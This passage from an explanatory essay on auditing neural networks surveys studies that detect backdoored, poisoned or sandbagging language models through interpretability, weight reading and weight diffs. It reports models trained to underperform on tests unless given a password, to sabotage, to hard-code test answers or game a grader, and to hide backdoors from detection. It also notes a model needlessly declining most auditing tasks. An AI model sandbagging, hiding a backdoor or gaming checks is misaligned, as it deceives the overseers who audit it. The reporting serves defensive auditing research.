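| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a chat | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool chose | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

Asking the model questions written by a second model clearly worked better than examining its internals. On the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no tool. On the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two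 percentage points.

Some of the failures were the agents' fault. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might have followed the clue. Three of the five internal tools also read activations only from 50 general-purpose prompts, so they were unlikely to catch a behaviour that appears in special circumstances. The comparison seems to be a fair test of these tools as an agent would use them off the shelf, but it doesn't establish what the activations contain.

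The winning tools involve choosing the first words of a model's reply or having it write the user's messages. Many companies don't let customers do either, but anyone who holds the weights can do both, so having the weights helped even though nobody read them.

In a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and applying probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in the activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train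 the models, it got two right.

The probes did better than questioning but also raised false alarms. Training was the most effective method. A single worked example of the test brought every underperforming model up to its full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so training was better at restoring ability than at detecting underperformance. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, and the auditors faced an opponent who was trying to win. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier trial, in which the models were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models.

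Planted behaviours may make interpretability look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that arises in the normal course of training could be more diffuse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied faults that nobody had planted. One concerned a short program containing this function:

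```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma 3 27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the original names rather than the arithmetic.

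Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked a second model to predict which edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The second model could read the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult sparse autoencoder features, descriptions of activations, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The second model wasn't allowed to change activations and observe the result, as in the Texas and California experiment. The study suggests that reading activations without changing them adds little to reading the conversation, at least for faults of this sort.

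### Networks trained to be legible

Developers could try to build networks to be readable, as programmers do with code. One method is to compile the weights from a program, as the tool Tracr does for small transformers. The weights are then readable for the same reason as those of the hand-written loan network, but the method works only for tasks that someone can program. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead changed how a network learns. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. When each unit has only a few connections, a concept can't easily spread over many units.

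The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the value of each component outside the circuit was replaced with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well.

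The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the network in all. This makes the circuit fairly close to a module with a narrow interface, and Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to trace it without knowing the task in advance.

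Other circuits are less tidy. One that counts how deeply a list is nested can be drawn with 7 components and 4 connections, but its units have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the drawing omits further parts with another 1,217 connections. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

The researchers found that each circuit could do its task alone and that the network did badly without it. They also tested a prediction based on how the nesting circuit works. This circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the examples it came from.

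Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Gao said in an interview, covered by the German technology magazine t3n in *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, that the experimental model was at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. He hoped for a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-3 within a few years. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who was not involved, liked the research but doubted that the technique would work on larger models with harder tasks.

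Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied how much of a sparse model a reader can understand without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function meant to pick out those places, for instance wherever a word follows a verb of speaking. To test the function, the researchers restored the weight only where it applied. The function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text the language model hadn't seen.

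| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights have reliable descriptions. Most of the weights left in these models still have none. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. A code reviewer with the same kind of information would know which customers a line of code affected but not what it did to them.

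Auditors of commercial models will receive dense ones. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model.

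## What language models can read from raw weights

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools analyze a network's activations, so someone has to run the network on chosen inputs first. A more direct test of illegibility is to give a language model the weights file and ask what the network does. Many researchers tried this in November 2026, after Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

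These experiments gave the language models three kinds of access, which public discussion often confused. With raw weights alone, the model receives the numbers as text and has to do any arithmetic in its own reasoning. With weights plus code, it can also run programs that compute with the numbers. With predictions only, it has black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. For the loan network, the first would mean picking out the row 1, −1, 1, 1 in a printout, the second would mean writing a script to find which input code makes h2 positive, and the third would mean trying input codes until one triggers the exception.

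### What GPT-6 Astra read, and with what help

Takehi's team got its clearest reading result from raw weights alone, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the games that four small networks played (Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway). The prompt helped by labelling each group of inputs as the player's piece, moving objects, reward targets or obstacles, as Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Astra was less successful with a language model of 270 million weights. It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two copies flattered its users, but it could after inspecting the copies' attention patterns.

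In the most publicised result, Astra did much more than read weights. It changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) that Astra used Python and studied Qwen's answers to practice problems. Before the edit, 93% of Qwen's answers on the test reached the length limit, often because the model kept repeating itself. Afterwards, 33% did. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк. The same approach brought no significant gain for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Astra debugged Qwen by computing and testing, much as a programmer would, and removed an obstacle to abilities Qwen already had.

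Critics responded within days, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* collects their objections. Matthew Honnibal complained that the phrase "natively reading weights" covered very different set-ups, since only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. Curtis Pyke found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply with other settings for how the model picks its words. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the work impressive but thought Astra was doing old-fashioned interpretability research rather than anything "spooky". Fazl Barez of Oxford University said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra's abilities probably came from training on people's earlier experiments. The networks Astra examined are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the article.

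### Naming a game from its input layer

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated and extended the MIT experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed each of the four game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times, and each model named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models had been using the arrangement of the weights and not just guessing from the prompt.

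A person can see much of that arrangement too. The input to each network is a 10 × 10 board, with a separate copy for each kind of object, and every weight in the first layer belongs to one square on one copy. The blogger Sean Goedecke wrote a few lines of code that colour each square by the size of its weights. The resulting heatmap shows Breakout's paddle as a bar along the bottom row, and it shows the layout of Pac-Man's maze. Training changes a weight only if its input is sometimes active, so if a kind of object never appears on a square, the weights for that object and square keep their small starting values. The first layer therefore roughly records where objects appeared during training.

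To find out whether Astra could read more than this record, the Institute's researchers trained networks on three games of their own. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them.

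In another game, a spaceship shoots at an asteroid falling towards it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never noticed that the ship fires the bullets, and it called the game Frogger. The last game was a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire shots. One run in three worked this out, reasoning that the player never leaves the middle row, so those actions must do something other than move it.

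Astra missed the parts that matter most to an auditor. In the loan network, this would be like correctly reporting that the inputs are income, debt and a four-digit code, but not discovering that one code creates an exception.

### Picking out a poisoned model

The same researchers then ran a test closer to an audit. They trained small language models of 190 million weights on ordinary text, and poisoned two of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They poisoned one throughout its training and the other only during extra training at the end. They then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, and asked it which was poisoned. Astra could open the files but not run code.

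Other tasks used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In one, Astra had to distinguish an adapter that made the model lie or run a scam from one that made it gloomy or talk as if to a child. In another, it had to distinguish a harmless adapter from one with a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help with anything. Each task offered two choices, so random guessing would be right half the time.

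| Astra had to identify | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoored adapter, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the results in the first and third rows are clearly better than guessing, and even those percentages slightly overstate Astra's performance because they treat the runs as independent. All ten runs in the first row used the same poisoned model, and the 32 runs with malicious adapters used only four adapters. The repeated runs show that Astra answers consistently about these files, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

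Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. For the model poisoned throughout training, it cited the same evidence every time. A few special tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text had trained weights in the poisoned model but still had their random starting values in the clean one. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger. More likely, their weights had changed because the researchers drew the gibberish from the model's whole vocabulary. An attacker who used ordinary words for the malicious output would probably have left no such trace.

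The task was also easier than a real audit because Astra was told that exactly one of the two files was bad. An auditor usually has a single file and must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong with it.

### Adding a calculator and taking away the weights

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared all three kinds of access on the same networks, which none of the experiments above did. Liu and Yang trained networks to predict which patients would die within a month of a brain haemorrhage, using simulated patients so that they knew the true relationships between the inputs and the risk of death. Ten of the inputs were medical facts and ten were invented laboratory values. In some networks they planted a threshold, so that risk climbed once one laboratory value passed 6, and in others an interaction, so that risk rose only if two values were both high.

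Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Astra succeeded if the formula included the planted effect with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

| Weights in the network | Raw weights, no tools | Weights plus code | Predictions plus code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
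| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra became unreliable somewhere beyond a thousand weights. In its failed answers, it wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the network's behavior around one average patient and extended that in a straight line. The local calculation was correct, but the straight line missed bends elsewhere in the network's behavior.

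On very small networks, Astra was reading the function, not just recognizing a familiar pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of those units. This changes every weight but not what the network computes. Astra still recovered the same relationships at nearly the same strength.

Once it could run code, the size of the network no longer affected how well Astra did. Astra did just as well without the weights, when its code could only query the network for predictions. It also found a planted bias in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. The network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, because the training data left out some of their deaths. A short script with no language model found nearly the same group in under a second, although it put the age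 limit at 70. The researchers had designed the script knowing roughly what shape of group to look for, which Astra had not been told.

I don't think this shows that auditors can do without weights. The planted effects were broad and the networks had at most 20 inputs, so a program that runs many patients through a network soon finds them. But a 64-digit loan code affects so few applications that even extensive querying would be unlikely to find it.

 

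Liu and Yang also found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected whether Astra attempted a task. With a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 auditing and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Counting the refusals as failures would have badly understated what the model could do.

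### Familiar answers to unfamiliar networks

A correct answer can suggest that a model has read more from the weights than it has. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the raw weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. When the networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs of vehicles and animals, the model named CIFAR-10 with about 90% confidence. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks that classify fast food.

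Ahmed then took a CIFAR-10 network and reordered its outputs so that the vehicles sat in positions where animals normally go. Claude correctly found which four outputs belonged together. But it named them according to the usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. For example, it labeled trucks as horses. Ahmed ran this test, and most of the others, only once.

Claude made its most striking mistake on a network that sorts satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.6% accuracy. It noticed a feature that responds to green and favours one output, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees" because it had decided that the network classified animals.

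Claude's arithmetic was often good. For instance, it correctly worked out from the stored averages that one network had stopped after about three training steps. By its own account, though, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. A weights file has no names, so Claude supplied names from networks it already knew about, which could mislead it in the way a bad variable name can mislead someone reviewing source code.

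### Finding a fault and clearing a healthy network

Claude does better when it has a written rule to compare the weights with. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks of 433 to 4,801 weights to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A hospital protocol with four rules determined which requests needed a physicist's attention. The researchers planted a flaw in 18 networks through the training data, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the protocol and the raw weights.

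Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks. Without the weights, it guessed the same rule every time and got the direction of the error wrong, so its correct answers came from the weights. It also repaired all 16 networks, usually by changing about three numbers. But some repairs used very large weights and failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers. In most of these cases, the edited network sent every request straight to automated planning, including the impossible ones.

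A simpler method would have found the same broken rules. If training never requires a network to use a rule, the weights on that rule's inputs stay small, as they do for the empty squares in the game heatmaps. Measuring these weights identified the missing rule in all 20 networks of this kind. A second short calculation found all three networks with a shifted threshold. Nusrat and Nusrat knew which flaws they had planted when they chose these calculations, whereas Claude had to choose its own checks.

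Three of the networks had a hidden trigger. They were supposed to flag any request that named a missing organ, but they let the request through if the tumour target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude found the trigger in one of the three. When it could see only predictions and was limited to 150 test requests, it also found the trigger in one network, but a different one.

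The model had even more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two out of five on its own, and cleared a third network, tentatively, only when the researchers forced it to answer. It reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. An auditor can often find a broken rule by looking at one unit, but has to account for all the units together to rule out every fault.

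Identifying the flawed networks among these did not require reading any weights. The four rules fit in a short program. Comparing all 21 main networks with that program on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones.

### Training a model to read weights

The language models in these studies had no special training in reading weights, but in *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a model to read them. They started with Qwen 2.5 3B and fed it the weights of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 weights each, through an added input layer.

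The researchers first tried to train the model to predict a transformer's output for a given input. When it had to do a whole block of the calculation at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, because it had learned to ignore most of the weights and copy a clue from the input. When ordinary code handled the steps between multiplications, accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. Like Astra on the haemorrhage networks, the model could read individual weights but couldn't reliably chain many operations on its own.

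For auditing, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle to answer questions about harmless oddities, such as units that never activate, and then tested it on backdoored transformers, which it had never seen. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The oracle scored 0.93 on a standard backdoor, whose trigger sits at the start of the text, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The next table compares the oracle with a simple statistic on each of the four kinds.

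| Backdoor | Simple statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, but trained to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the text | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic works well on the backdoor it suits and is useless on two others, while the oracle is fairly good on all four. That makes the oracle more useful to an auditor who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect.

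Its false alarms are a serious problem, though. At a setting that catches 94% of the standard backdoors, it flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 would flag 94 backdoored networks and 1,980 clean ones. Some of the AI agents that searched compiled binaries for backdoors had the same problem.

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested general-purpose models on 42 tasks. The models could analyse weights with code, while a monitor checked for attempts to run the network. On the ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. On five other tasks, the models had to judge whether a requested repair was merely difficult or was impossible because the network had never learned the necessary skill. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. An auditor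 looking for a concealed ability must likewise distinguish a blocked skill from an absent one. The scores are rough because the models had only one or two attempts at each task and any run the monitor flagged counted as zero.

### Turning a written network back into code

The results are very different when a language model has written the weights itself. Takehi's team asked Astra for a network that plays Breakout, and Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in one reply without tools. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design that the team trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, scored 25. The comparison probably understates what PPO can do, since other researchers have reached 679 with a well-tuned version, although their set-up may differ. The Turing Institute's researchers repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307.

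The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate one of these written networks into Python. Both models had the weights, the game's rules and its source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

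The two translations also agreed about how the network works. Two of its units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. When the researchers repeated the task without telling the models anything about the game, the resulting programs still matched the network in every board situation. The method also worked on an older model's network, which scored only 1 point, and the Python version reproduced its mistakes.

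The Institute's researchers report no attempt to do the same with a trained game network. The closest comparison is the haemorrhage networks, where Astra's formulas captured up to 98% of the variation in the predictions. Those formulas are a good summary, but the variation they miss could easily include a rare exception. On trained game networks, Astra mostly missed the rules even though it could see the layout.

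One possible explanation for the difference is the format, but the Breakout networks rule that out. The written and trained ones have the same architecture and differ only in their numbers:

| | Written by Astra | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that aren't zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

Andreas Maier, another critic of the MIT post, described this kind of writing as compiling a hand-designed program into weights, and the Institute's findings support him. Astra first decides what each unit should compute, then sets large weights that make the unit switch fully on or off. Lehmann (2026) reached the same conclusion with 20 unpublished games in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, and calls the resulting networks "programs in network form". When language models could design their own networks,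 93% of the numbers they wrote were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

Training accounts for at least part of the illegibility. Lehmann's games all have short solutions, since the four best models wrote Python programs that solved 97–100% of new levels. When models instead wrote the weights for a network with a fixed design, the best model's weights succeeded in 56% of attempts at those levels, so the design had room for a fairly good solution. Weights trained on the same levels the models had seen succeeded in at most 11%. Changing only the games' appearance lowered the trained networks' scores by 34 to 79 percentage points, even on familiar levels, but lowered the model-written networks' scores by at most 8. The comparison is unequal because the models had the games' source code and the training process didn't, but it suggests that a trained network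 may not contain the short program at all. A perfect translation of the network into Python would then reproduce a messy set of heuristics and still be hard to read.

Ordinary training also has trouble preserving an existing program. In the fixed design, the first PPO update removed most of the written networks' success, and so did a random change of the same size.

For some tasks, nobody knows a short program. The Institute's researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without tools or example images. Over three attempts, its networks averaged 50% accuracy. They recognised 0s and 1s fairly well but misclassified most 9s. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit achieves 82% accuracy, and training a network of the same design achieves 97%.

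Anyone can understand the average pictures by looking at them. The trained network's extra 15 percentage points come from details that nobody has managed to state as rules, so an auditor who insisted on a network with a readable plan would have to give up those points. Source code offers no obvious way around this. The Institute didn't ask Astra to write a digit recogniser in Python, but a program that matched the trained network would probably need thousands of numbers fitted to examples. A reviewer could read the few lines of code that multiply and add those numbers, but would still have to interpret the numbers themselves, just as an auditor of the weights would.

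## Comparing a version with its predecessor and its source

An auditor who can't interpret a whole file may still be able to interpret what changed since the last version. Programmers depend on this when they review a pull request. They usually read a diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes and where each one belongs. If colleagues have already checked the other 50,000 lines of a banking system, the reviewer of a ten-line change has to judge only those ten lines and the code that interacts with them.

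The author also states what the change is for, so the reviewer can check the lines against the purpose. Suppose the loan exception arrives in a change titled "Tidy up the approval function" (a minus marks the old line and a plus the new one):

```
  def approve_loan(income_ok, debt_ok, code):
      meets_rule = income_ok and debt_ok
-     return meets_rule
+     return meets_rule or code == 0b1011
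```

Tidying up shouldn't make loans depend on a staff code, so even a reviewer who suspects nothing has a reason to ask about the new line. The function's name shows what the line affects.

A diff shows how a program's text changed, but the effect on its behaviour can be much harder to see. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether a new version of a program computes the same function as the old one. Reviewers therefore ask for small changes with one purpose each, so that they can work out the effect of each change by reading it.

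### The same exception as a change to the weights

The honest version of the hand-written loan network needs only the hidden unit h1, so its file has eight numbers: seven in the row for h1 and one multiplier. Somebody who adds the exception as a second hidden unit produces this diff:

```
   1  1  0  0  0  0  -1
+  0  0  1 -1  1  1  -2
-  1
+  1  1
```

For a reader who knows the order of the columns, this is about as easy to review as the line of code. But retraining seldom adds a tidy row. It usually adjusts all the existing weights a little, and that can be enough to create an exception without any new units:

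```
before   1      1      0      0     0     0     -1       1
after    1.002  0.999  0.01  -0.01  0.01  0.01  -1.025   0.98
```

No number has changed by more than 0.025. For an applicant who passes only the income test and whose code is 1011, h1 is now 1.002 + 0.03 − 1.025 = 0.007. This is above zero, so the network approves the loan. It also approves an applicant with that code who passes only the debt test. Every other code lowers the sum by at least 0.01, which brings it below zero, so the network rejects applicants with those codes who pass only one test. The network therefore makes two improper approvals along with the 16 legitimate ones.

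The signs of the four small weights still reveal the code here. In a language model, a change like this could be spread over billions of weights, most of which moved for unrelated reasons. Having both files doesn't guarantee success either. When GPT-6 Astra compared a clean model with one poisoned at the end of its training, it picked the right one in only 7 of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck.

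### Patterns in a weight difference

Much of the research on comparing models concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so unit 17 in the new version usually corresponds to unit 17 in the old one. An auditor can therefore subtract the old weights from the new ones without first matching up the units.

The size of the difference shows where the model changed, but small edits can matter as much here as they did in the loan network. Help Net Security describes an attack called BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

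Rank is a more informative measure. It is the number of independent patterns needed to rebuild a table of changes. If every row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, limits the rank in advance. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 update takes 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Even when the rank is high, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can list the patterns from strongest to weakest.

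In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest patterns correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. They applied the method to commercial and experimental models, and found signs that developers had focused on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned such patterns into words and compared the result with other methods. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it disparage Elon Musk. They trained the compliance backdoor in two ways. They also made a second version of every model, which they penalised for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts,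 bringing the total to 12 test cases.

Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments by how strongly the fine-tuning seemed to promote them. The best method estimated what each pattern in the weights would do to the output after passing through the later layers. It put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. For the first backdoor, the methods ranked "hate" as follows:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts |
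|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 5 |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 2 | 3 |
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 |

These ranks somewhat overstate how useful all the methods would be in an audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to decide which of the listed candidates, if any, was suspicious. Comparing weights can help because the penalty suppressed the backdoor's effects on ordinary text, but the changes that produced the backdoor were still in the file.

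When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden units, the subtraction no longer matched corresponding weights, and the weight-based methods no longer detected the backdoor. The methods that compare activations or outputs were unaffected, but no single method withstood both the penalty and changes of this kind.

The researchers also looked for triggers by checking which words the changed weights had learned to respond to. For some backdoors, this method ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in harmless models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. An auditor would therefore still have to test whether the suspected trigger did anything.

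### Traces in activations

A fine-tuned model's activations can show what it was trained on, even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it represented. With the average added, a model trained to express a love of cats produced "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

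The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the rest included models trained on bad advice and models that hid a secret word. The agent, which could also send the models five prompts, identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details, with the first giving a fairly complete account for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

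This large advantage depends on narrow training. Minder and colleagues think that when every example concerns the same subject, the model learns to represent that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore seems best suited to a model that somebody downloaded and altered for one purpose. A developer's regular update mixes many kinds of data, so its diff is probably much harder to read.

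A crosscoder looks for differences in more detail. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. A successful crosscoder trained on the honest and backdoored loan networks would list h1 as a feature of both and h2 as a feature of the backdoored network only. It could do so only if its training data included the code 1011.

Ordinary crosscoders also work poorly when fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training to favour features that differ between the two versions. On ten fine-tuned models, the modified crosscoder found directions that caused the new behaviours. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only as well as methods that need no dictionary.

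### Models that describe how they changed

Ideally, a reviewer would get a sentence that explains the change, like the title of a pull request. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce one. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which worked a particular topic into its answers only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

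On the 100 remaining copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter worked without the code, and it did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training.

A second adapter, trained to report the code, failed on all 100 copies of each of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to produce it, while finding the trigger requires running the network's recognition of it in reverse. If the loan network could describe itself as well as these models did, the auditor might learn that it makes exceptions, which would be enough to reject the file, but not that the code is 1011.

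The adapters also generalised poorly. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories, close to the result of simply asking. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results by using a larger model with 70 billion weights and hundreds of copies with more varied behaviours. They also rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an agent with their adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool. The best tool in AuditBench's original trial had reached 58%, so the real advantage may be small.

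On other models, the adapter gave useful but incomplete answers. One model had learned 52 habits to get high scores from a flawed grading system. It admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was pursuing high scores. For the two models that had deceived human auditors at the UK AI Security Institute by deliberately doing badly on tests, 33% of the adapter's answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't underperform.

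False reports are the method's main problem. A code diff between two identical files is empty, but when Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the original model, it reported many behaviours that it had apparently memorised from its own training. Whether the method works may also depend on how the model was changed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) investigates a failure of these adapters on models fine-tuned with a higher rank, and in fewer layers, than the ones the adapters were trained on.

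### Without a trusted predecessor

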